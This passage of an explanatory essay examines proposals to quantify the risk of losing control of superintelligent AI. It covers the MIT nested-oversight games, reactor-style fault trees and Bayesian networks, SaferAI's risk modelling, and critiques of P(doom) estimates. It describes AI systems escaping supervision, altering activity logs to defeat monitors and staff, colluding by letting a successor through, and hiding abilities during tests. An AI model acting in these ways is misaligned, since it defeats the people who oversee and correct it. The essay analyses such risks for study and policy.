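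A company that had to calculate its own Compton constant would face the same choices. It could report a risk of 48% based on Debate or 91% based on Wargames without changing its system or its safeguards. The standard method that Tegmark wants companies to agree on would therefore have to specify both the game and the gap. Specifying the gap is harder, because researchers can compare and improve games, but nobody can rate a superintelligence that doesn't exist.

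Tegmark's figure may also include judgements that are not in the paper. In late 2025 he debated Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan. The Cognitive Revolution published the transcript as *Superintelligence*. When the host asked for his P(doom), Tegmark assumed in his answer that there would still be nothing like an FDA for AI. His answer therefore depends on a view about how companies behave without regulation, which the ratings of language models can't measure. It also concerns catastrophe and not only escape, as does the "existential threat" in the newspaper's report.

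In the same debate, Ball put his P(doom) at 0.01%. According to the podcast's host, Ball later wrote that he had made up the number on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Tegmark's 90% is harder to assess because it might be a measured failure rate, a formula applied to an assumed gap, or his overall judgement. He may have explained it more fully in an interview listed by the Lifeboat Foundation, which includes about eight minutes on the Compton constant. But by the standard he sets for companies, he should publish how he derived his own figure.

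### What the model leaves out

In all four games, the experimenters told Houdini to resist. The results therefore estimate how often oversight fails when a system tries to defeat it, not how likely a system is to try. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a superintelligence would attempt to escape and a 90% chance that an attempt would defeat its supervisors. The overall risk would then be 27%, and would reach 90% only if an attempt were certain. A full estimate would need a probability for each condition in the chain, as in reactor engineers' estimates of accident risk.

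Engels and colleagues list the reliance on instructions as a limitation. They would have preferred to train models to behave adversarially over time, but many of the models' owners don't allow outsiders to retrain them. It isn't clear how this biases the results. A model that is only following instructions might perform below its ability, so a system with its own reasons to escape could be more dangerous. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to take part in Wargames, the escape game, so often that the researchers couldn't rate it and left it out. The results for that game therefore cover only models that complied.

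The model also treats a system as trustworthy once a Guard has beaten it. A real company that caught a system planting a fault in a program would have good reason not to let it supervise anything. Supporters of nested oversight expect supervision to help make the stronger system trustworthy, for example by correcting it during training, but the games only measure whether the Guard wins. A real chain would need a further process between steps to turn a defeated opponent into a reliable supervisor. That process could fail too, so leaving it out makes oversight look easier than it is.

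The model's assumption that developers can't recover from a failure has the opposite effect. One lost contest means the whole chain has failed, and the developer can't notice the problem later, shut the system down or fall back on a second safeguard. This is too pessimistic for systems of limited ability. OpenAI, for example, was still able to respond after its agents hacked into another company in 2026. The assumption is easier to defend for superintelligence, and the researchers write that people may get only one chance to control the first superhuman systems.

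Multiplying the steps together assumes they are independent, but the researchers only tested single steps. They warn that failures in a real chain could be linked, so errors might compound or partly cancel out. In the three-step example, each Guard wins 82% of the time and the chain succeeds 56% of the time. If a single weakness decided all three contests, the Guards would all win or all lose, and the chain would succeed 82% of the time. But a Houdini that fooled the first Guard would become the next supervisor and might deliberately let the following system through.

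The largest uncertainty probably comes from extending the lines so far. The models' general ratings run from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, which is narrower than the 400-point gap. Even if the first Guard were the weakest model tested, the final Houdini would have a rating of 1503, well above the strongest. The calculation assumes that both lines continue straight into this region without leveling off. Small errors there make a large difference. If a Guard is 300 points behind in game skill instead of 400, its chance of winning a single contest is 15% instead of 9%, and if it is 500 points behind, the chance is 5%. According to the summary post, the line in Wargames fits the Guards much better than the Houdinis, so it is less reliable for skill at escaping.

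The ratings for general ability are uncertain too. Engels and his co-authors call them a reasonable but imperfect measure and cite a critique of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The games are also simplified. The researchers tested Mafia only with five villagers and one killer, and they expect that adding more killers or other roles could change the slopes. Gemini 2.0 Flash refereed every game of Wargames and was also one of the models tested as players. None of the Guards was a person, so the study doesn't measure how reliably people would supervise the first AI system, as they would have to in any real chain.

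Engels and his colleagues call their work a first small step and recommend trying the method on more realistic tasks, such as training a model or testing safeguards against a model that may be hostile. They write that the win probability in such settings would estimate the Compton constant. Their formula gives the Guard's chance of winning, so they presumably mean one minus that probability.

Other researchers can also check the existing results, because Engels and colleagues published their code. Every model in the study dates from early 2025 or before, and developers have released many stronger ones since. Anyone with access to the newer models could run the same four games and see whether the results fall on the old lines. If they did, we would have more reason to trust the figures for a 400-point gap. If the newer Houdinis or Guards were far from their predicted ratings, the success rates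 in the table and any estimate of the Compton constant based on them would have to change.

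## Building an estimate from parts, as reactor engineers do

Specialists in risk modelling would add the parts that the MIT calculation leaves out, such as whether a system would try to escape and whether people could recover if it escaped. They also want developers to provide more than the percentage Tegmark asks for: a documented model of the possible accident, with a range of probabilities for each step and a record of the evidence and assumptions, so that an independent auditor could examine each part.

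SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risk, has developed this view in the most detail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which regulators require developers to model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The system would combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events, as engineers and regulators do in the five industries the paper surveys, which include nuclear power, aviation and finance. AI developers can't yet offer such guarantees, because they train their systems on data instead of designing the inner workings by hand.

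Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) write in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a prediction of a tenfold rise in damage is much easier to refute than a prediction that damage will rise "significantly".

After a workshop with 22 experts, researchers from SaferAI, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley and several other organisations reviewed the field in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). They note that Europe's code of practice for AI developers requires "state of the art" risk modelling, although nobody has agreed on what that is. They say the example that inspires them most is a 1975 study of nuclear reactors.

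### How the Reactor Safety Study worked

Before that study, the US government relied on expert opinion. In 1957 the Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at about one in a million per reactor per year. The Commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of that probability.

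The commission promoted nuclear power and wanted better evidence that it was safe. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine, a member of the commission's staff, led a three-year project that cost $3 million. They could not count accidents, because there had never been a meltdown of the kind they were studying, so they estimated how often individual pieces of equipment failed and combined those estimates to work out how likely a meltdown was.

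They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree begins with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. Some paths end in a safe shutdown and others in a damaged core. A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. It begins with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and traces it back through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. When two things must both fail, engineers multiply their probabilities (an AND gate). When either failure is enough, they use an OR gate:

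P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the reactor, and each fails to start one time in 20. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 400. Both also need electricity from the same supply, which fails one time in 200. Emergency cooling therefore fails about 0.75% of the time, mostly because of the shared supply. If a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, this path to core damage has a probability of about 7.5 in a million per year. Engineers repeat the calculation for every path and add up the results. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives a typical total of 3.8 in 100,000 per reactor per year, or one damaged core every 26,316 years.

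The calculation for the pumps assumes that one pump's failure doesn't change the probability that the other will fail. Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised after the study, don't need that assumption. They are diagrams of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. Suppose one plant in ten has poor maintenance, and pumps fail 32% of the time there and 2% of the time elsewhere. The average pump still fails 5% of the time, but both pumps fail 1.06% of the time, over four times as often as the earlier calculation gives. The network can also be used to update probabilities from evidence. If an inspector finds one pump broken and knows nothing else about the plant, the chance that the other will fail rises from 5% to 21%.

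When nobody has measured a probability, risk analysts ask specialists to estimate it. This method, called expert elicitation, is a more careful version of the 1957 poll. In the protocol SaferAI uses, each expert makes an estimate alone, discusses it with the others, and then estimates again. The organisers combine the second estimates. For every quantity, the expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Asking in this order is meant to reduce overconfidence.

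### The regulator disowns the total

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation that January, published the final report in October 1975. In its press release, the NRC said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities, and that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

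Critics attacked the calculations, and Morris Udall, who chaired the responsible House committee, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings. In July 1977 the NRC set up a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group praised the method. It could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it found that their uncertainty ranges were generally greatly understated. Rasmussen's team often had too little data, had no good way to quantify failures with a common cause, and used some questionable statistics. The reviewers also found that the team had evaded some good criticisms of its draft and that the summary gave readers too much confidence in the results.

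Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen's estimate of the risk was too high or too low, but "we were sure that they greatly understated the uncertainty in their conclusions".

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. In the policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the commission withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the study's figure for the overall risk of an accident as reliable. Staff could still use the study's method to compare designs or rank possible accidents by importance, but they could estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail only if they had adequate data. From then on, anyone who requested the study would also receive the Lewis report.

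Two months later an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks of coolant and mistakes by operators as important routes to a meltdown, and the accident involved both. The commissions that investigated it called for more risk assessment. By 1982 the NRC's chairman considered the method important for licensing, regulation and the design of new reactors, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock. In 1989 the NRC published a draft of an updated study covering five plants and commissioned a peer review. The NRC now gives probabilistic risk assessment a major role and combines it with engineers' qualitative judgement.

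The accident supported the team's list of dangers, but a single accident could not confirm its probabilities, and specialists went on arguing about them. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concluded that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and its error ranges 13 times too narrow. If so, Rasmussen's team was too pessimistic about reactors and too confident in its calculations. The Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body, accepted that the ranges were perhaps too narrow but not that they were necessarily "greatly understated", according to *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal paper named after the study's report number.

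This history is awkward for Tegmark's proposal, because the regulator withdrew its support for the overall probability. The list of ways a reactor could fail and the comparisons between them survived. Overall figures have since regained some standing, since US regulators now have a numerical limit for core damage. But by 1981 engineers could compare the study's predictions with the operating record of American reactors, and no such record exists for superintelligence.

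### The parts of a loss-of-control model

A fault tree for losing control of an AI system would have "the system operates outside human control and nobody can regain it" at the top. For the case where the system itself resists control, the model needs at least these parts:

- capability, meaning whether the system could defeat the controls on it if it tried, for instance by hacking or by persuading staff;
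- harmful tendency, or how likely the system is to use such abilities against its developer's wishes;
- opportunity, which depends on its access to the internet, passwords, money and computing power;
- failure of safeguards, such as monitors and limits on what the system can do;
- failure to detect and recover, in which staff notice too late or can't shut the system down;
- exposure, meaning how many copies run, how often and for how long;
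- dependence, or the ways in which one of these parts makes another more likely.

The MIT games covered capability and the failure of safeguards together, with the tendency fixed by instruction. Murray and colleagues quote a shorter formula from a framework by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and her co-authors. It multiplies the probabilities that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. To adapt it to loss of control, a modeller would replace the term for misuse with one for the system's own tendency. This is a large change because analysts can study criminals' motives and past behaviour, but they have little experience of what a highly capable AI system would try to do.

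The gradual route, in which people hand control to AI systems bit by bit, needs a separate branch because a safeguard that blocks attacks would not prevent it. An OR gate would join this branch to the first.

### A worked chain

Suppose a developer wants to know the probability of losing control of one model during a year of use. The model has the company's passwords and can reach the internet, so it has the opportunity. The developer estimates a 0.1 probability that the model is able to escape its controls, a 0.2 probability that it tries if it is able, a 0.1 probability that the safeguards fail to stop the attempt, and a 0.2 probability that staff then fail to notice and recover in time. The result is

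0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0004

or one in 2,500. These numbers are invented, as anyone's would largely be at present.

Suppose each of the four estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction. If all four are three times too high, the true risk is 0.000005, or one in 200,000. If all four are three times too low, it is 0.03, or about one in 30. The top of this range is more than 6,500 times the bottom.

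Independent errors are unlikely to all point the same way, so risk modellers run Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each input from its range and multiplies the values together. Suppose each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the truth, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The product then has a 90% chance of being within a factor of nine, which gives a range from 0.00004 to 0.004. But errors in the same direction are plausible when the same people supply all the estimates, because someone who is optimistic about one input will tend to be optimistic about the others. SaferAI allows for this by drawing all the values in each simulated case from one expert's estimates.

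The four estimates could all be correct on average and the answer still be wrong. Suppose the safeguards and the staff both depend on the same activity logs, and the model can alter the logs. The chance that the safeguards fail then becomes 0.5, and the chance that staff fail to recover becomes 0.6:

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.006

This is 15 times the original estimate. It is also outside the range of 0.00004 to 0.004, which allowed for errors in the inputs but not for a missing connection between them. Even if the developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that the logs have this weakness, a Bayesian network would give a risk of about 0.001, more than twice the original estimate. The developer would learn that inspecting the logs may be more useful than refining any of the four estimates.

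The total risk also rises with exposure, such as the number of copies running, but treating those copies as independent can overstate it. If 100 copies each had an independent 0.04% risk, the chance of losing control of at least one would be 3.9%. But the copies are the same model, so either all of them are able and inclined to escape or none are, and the chance that all are is 2%. If they are, and each copy's attempt has an independent 2% chance of beating both the safeguards and the staff, at least one succeeds 87% of the time, which makes the overall risk 1.7%. That risk can't exceed 2% however many copies the developer runs, so evidence about the model's abilities and tendencies becomes more important as the number of copies grows.

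### Attempts to estimate the whole risk

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew a fault tree for superintelligence in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2017). The tree covers a system that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself, and it includes human decisions about research and management as well as features of the system. The event it models is close to the one Tegmark cares about, but Barrett and Baum meant the tree as a foundation for later estimates and did not calculate an overall probability.

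In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand the value of power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
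| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause very great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The first two premises concern whether anyone builds such systems, and the last concerns how bad the outcome would be. The probabilities of the middle three multiply to about 10%, which is the closest his argument comes to a Compton constant. But that figure covers every such system in the world up to 2070, while a developer would have to report the probability for a particular model under particular safeguards.

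Carlsmith's reviewers published their own estimates, which ranged from a tiny fraction of 1% to over 75%. Many gave a probability for each premise. This showed readers where the reviewers disagreed, as supporters of splitting the question into parts hope, but it did not reduce the disagreement. Splitting can also lower an estimate. Murray and colleagues warn that a detailed chain includes only the routes somebody thought to write down, whereas experts judging a broad event may allow for many routes without listing them.

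Wisakanto and her co-authors, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, made the search for routes more systematic. As Jackson and colleagues describe the framework, assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, its access to the world and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forwards from each feature to possible harms and backwards from each harm to its possible causes. They then record their assumptions and rate likelihood and severity in broad bands, each spanning orders of magnitude, which suit the state of the evidence better than exact percentages. Assessors could include loss of control among the dangers they consider, but the framework doesn't include an estimate of how likely it is. SaferAI's researchers also think the framework may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

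### SaferAI's method and its test on cyberattacks

SaferAI published its own method in December 2025. Its researchers choose a set of scenarios, break each into steps, and estimate the risk without AI. They then select tests of AI ability that bear on the steps, ask experts how much an AI system with a given test result would change each step, and combine the answers in a Bayesian network. For cyberattacks, the network computes

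expected damage per year = attackers × attacks per attacker per year × P(success) × damage per success

The probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities of the steps, such as getting into a network and spreading through it.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They invited 43 security specialists to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. These specialists worked on only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, and each had to make 50 estimates. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible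 results.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two it fell, which is surprising because better tools should help criminals. The researchers offer two explanations. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, and they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average. So the way an estimator expresses uncertainty, which has nothing to do with hacking, may have helped turn an increase in risk into a decrease.

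On ransomware, where human and language model estimates could be compared directly, their probabilities were within 6% of each other on average. But the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The gap grows because the factors are multiplied. If three factors are each 70% lower, their product is 97% lower. The researchers published their exact numbers so that other specialists could say which ones are wrong, and don't recommend using them for decisions.

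A small experiment suggests that this kind of checking can work. The researchers gave a security expert twelve baseline probabilities to review, after secretly falsifying three of them along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. A test of one expert on three false numbers is weak evidence, but an auditor who couldn't catch planted errors would be useless. The expert also knew from experience roughly what the answers should be, an advantage that no auditor of a superintelligence model would have.

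The SaferAI researchers believe the method also applies to loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Several of its steps would need to change. There is no baseline risk of losing control of an AI system in a world without AI, so the experts would have nothing to adjust upwards. The method also relies on past incidents to choose scenarios and on test scores to update them. A system that hides its abilities during tests would make every estimate based on those tests too low. Murray and colleagues expect that once a risk model includes the chance of hidden ability, whether from deliberate concealment or careless testing, that chance will outweigh every other input.

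They also don't claim that the method works for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. The gradual handover of decisions to AI seems closer to that kind of risk than to a cyberattack, so the method covers, at best, loss of control through escape.

The group at Berkeley has proposed a Bayesian network that estimates whether the risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks exceeds a limit. It includes defences as well as attacks, but Jackson and colleagues report two weaknesses that would matter even more for loss of control. A standard network can't represent feedback, such as a system that changes its behaviour after its developer changes the monitoring. The number of probabilities needed for an event also doubles with each yes-or-no influence on it, so an event with ten influences needs 1,024, one for each combination.

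### Problems the modellers have not solved

Jackson and colleagues openly acknowledge in their 2026 workshop paper that much remains to be done. The paper's scope is also narrower than Tegmark's demand. It concentrates on misuse for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and covers only "subsets" of the risk of losing control.

Dependence between inputs, the weak point Lewis found in the reactor study, is still a weak point in AI risk models. Most current models treat their inputs as independent. According to the workshop report, this is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be connected, and one with ten inputs has 45. Estimating all the connections can add more uncertainty than it removes, so some participants preferred simpler models. Modellers also have not agreed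 on which kind of diagram suits which risk, and groups that choose differently will have trouble comparing their results. Cybersecurity specialists share a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, but nobody has made an equivalent for loss of control.

Most models also describe a single moment, but attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Participants thought modellers should revise their work whenever something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable system, not just once a year. They worried that there are too few modellers to keep up.

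The inputs are also hard to estimate. Tests show whether a system has an ability but not how likely the system is to use it in the world, so modellers ask experts to estimate that likelihood. Few people understand both AI and the danger in question. Language models could supply estimates cheaply, but asking an AI system how dangerous AI systems are is somewhat circular, especially if a more capable system might have reasons to influence the answer.

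No one can check the final number against historical records, as insurers can with flood models, because the catastrophes being modeled have not happened. The workshop's participants suggested checking parts of a model by experiment and testing whether its conclusions hold under reasonable changes to the inputs. They also expect the field to need several models of the same risk. Even if two models gave very different totals, both might show that the same safeguard would help most. The NRC took a similar position in 1979, when it allowed its staff to compare risks but not to rely on the study's overall figure.

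Some open questions concern institutions. Several participants thought developers should build the basic models and outsiders should challenge them, and the paper adds that no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it. Participants favoured publishing general findings but showing detailed scenarios and numbers only to trusted bodies, since a good model of an attack could help an attacker. This would limit public checking, which supporters of a mandatory number see as one of its main benefits.

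The most basic problem is that nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail. Rasmussen's team knew what a reactor was for and what its parts did, and even they needed imagination to find the important accident sequences. AI systems, by contrast, perform an open-ended range of tasks, and their abilities can change with each new version. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that their models omit some routes to harm, and for simplicity they set the probability of those routes to zero.

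Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may produce lower bounds, meaning that the true risk is at least as high as the estimate. A lower bound can justify stopping a release if the risk from known routes to losing control is already too high. But a developer that added up the probabilities of every route it could think of and got 0.0004 couldn't use that figure to justify a release, because it wouldn't know how much risk came from the routes it had missed.

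## The argument that no such probability can be justified

Risk modellers worry that a developer's total would leave out part of the danger. A more basic objection is that nobody can currently justify such a total. In 2024 the Princeton University computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are mostly guesses and that governments should not base policy on them. They republished the essay in 2026 with "(still)" added to the title. By then such estimates were driving public debate more than ever but, in their view, had become no more rigorous.

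They discuss P(doom) rather than the Compton constant. But the two central unknowns they name are whether anyone will develop superintelligence and whether people will lose control of it, and Tegmark wants companies to calculate the probability of the second.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that limits people's freedom, unlike someone betting on a horse, has to explain why. If its reason is a probability, the forecaster has to be able to explain that probability. They appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not restrict people because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on publishing AI models for anyone to use. The burden would fall on people who benefit from open models, and a number based on intuition would not be a good enough reason to impose it.

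A forecaster could justify a probability with past cases or a theory. Failing that, she could ask people to trust her judgement. The essay rejects all three as grounds for a probability of extinction from AI.

### Past cases and theories

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer chooses, which is good enough for selling insurance. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but could also be classed with other failed negotiations or other withdrawals from international agreements.

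Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is much further from anything in the historical record. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these is much help in estimating whether people could control a superintelligence. A reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, suggested using encounters between societies with unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. Starting from the Aztecs gives a far higher probability than starting from the industrial revolution, and there is no evidence to show which is the better choice.

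A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The physicists who studied whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere also had a theory to work from.

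Extrapolation can go badly wrong without such a theory, even when data are plentiful. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal fitted a curve to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extended it to a death toll equal to the whole human population. The result was a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism will cause extinction in the next 50 years. The blogger advises readers not to take this seriously, because the data span about three orders of magnitude in deaths and the extrapolation adds another seven. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

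For AI, the unknowns concern technological progress and government, which nobody knows how to model mathematically. The attempts Narayanan and Kapoor discussed in 2024 compared AI systems with the number of computations in a human brain and did not deal with loss of control. The MIT group's later paper does, but its curves extend well past the strongest model tested, which is the weakness titotal describes.

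*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* applies a related standard to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that superintelligence would kill everyone. The paper argues that their prediction is credible only if it follows from a theory supported by evidence, and that a theory that predicts nothing about earlier systems cannot be tested in time. The MIT method does better by this standard because it predicts how newer models should perform in its games.

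### Judgement and track records

Many people trust a weather forecaster without asking for her reasons, because she has often been right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can earn this kind of trust for predictions of extinction. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, her record would not make that prediction more believable.

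Rare events also make forecasting skill hard to measure. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of one in a million scores almost zero. Luck on ordinary questions changes scores by much more than 0.0001, which hides the difference between the two forecasts.

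The essay illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters who answer different sets of questions. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Someone would have to score about a trillion of their forecasts, or about a hundred million with a logarithmic score, to have a 95% chance of seeing that the other forecaster is better. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating the probability of rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

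This goes too far, because the trillion figure depends on the two forecasters answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out. On the same assumptions, roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough for the Brier score, or about 1,000 if all the events had true probabilities below 1%. Someone could collect that many questions, but they would probably concern things like earthquakes and lotteries, and concluding that skill at forecasting those carries over to AI would require a further assumption. The example of the election forecaster is therefore a better argument than the arithmetic.

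### How far apart the estimates are

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduced the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the most elaborate exercise of this kind. From June to October 2022, 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) debated and could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds. The median probability they gave for extinction by 2100 from all causes, not only AI, was 6% among specialists and 1% among superforecasters.

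In a follow-up study, available by 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to find out why they disagreed. The commentator Richard Hanania reproduced results from a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, probably one of a series by the research group AI Impacts. Most recently, the columnist Tim Harford described the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems do the forecasting.

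| Who answered | When | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3%, middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38%, upper quartile 1% |
| Concerned group in the follow-up | By 2024 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group in the follow-up | By 2024 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
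| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | Median 10%, middle half from 1% to 25% |
| Automated forecasters | September 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | Below 0.5% by 2030, below 5% by 2050 |

Much of the variation in the last column comes from differences between the questions. An existential catastrophe or extreme disempowerment can leave people alive but permanently without power over their future. An event that kills a billion people leaves most of humanity alive. None of the questions is conditional on superintelligence, so none of the answers estimates the Compton constant.

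People disagree widely even when they answer the same question. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a figure about eight times the median superforecaster's, and the upper-quartile expert's figure was at least 100 times the lower-quartile superforecaster's. In the follow-up, the two groups' figures differed by a factor of about 170. The organisers had picked the follow-up's participants because they disagreed, so this gap shows how far apart two camps can be but does not measure how opinion divides in general.

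The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a second survey, it gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". titotal reports that the median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which caused the drop. In a personal comment under the institute's announcement, an employee suggested that the tournament's participants would be less easily swayed because most had already formed considered views. That seems likely, but a much smaller effect could still change an estimate tenfold. A regulator that asked developers for a number would also have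 to prescribe the format.

### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published figures are inflated. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They write that a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment in parts of the AI safety community.

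Some people who take the danger seriously share this suspicion. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) says that risk from AI is important but that people who treat disaster as nearly certain have made a mistake somewhere. He thinks the arguments people discover and pass on are not a fair sample of those that exist, and that long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts should leave people less sure of the conclusion.

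The tournament gives this some support. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in extinction risks, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. These figures come from a passage of the full report that a reader quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The difference could help explain why the experts gave higher probabilities. It doesn't show that they were wrong, because people who had become convinced of the danger for good reasons would also go to such meetups.

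Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the way platforms score forecasts. Under a logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a figure near the top of their range. In a footnote, they add that such scoring rewards people for reporting the average of their range when their "true belief" might be closer to the median.

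This may not be a bias. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. Her median is 0.01%, but her probability that the disaster will happen is the average, which is about 1%. Anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the 1%.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than specialists. On four measures of AI ability, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad,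 which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

The superforecasters did worse than the specialists on the questions closest to the subject, which weakens one piece of advice in the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who gave any weight to the estimates should prefer those of the superforecasters, because specialists had done worse in past research.

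That doesn't make the specialists' higher estimates of extinction right, since someone can predict the pace of AI correctly and still misjudge whether people will control it. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' accuracy with their views on long-term risk and found almost no correlation. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether track records show which estimate of extinction risk is right, and so far they don't. The best forecasters might still know something about the danger, but they disagree about it.

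On the short-term questions, the median forecast was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that combining forecasts would improve forecasts of extinction, because averaging removes only the errors that people don't share.

Waiting may not settle the matter quickly either. The participants who were most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, so most of those outcomes won't show which group is right. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases, which suggests that the figures partly reflect a general view of how fragile the world is, as the follow-up study also found.

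### Whether it is better to have no number

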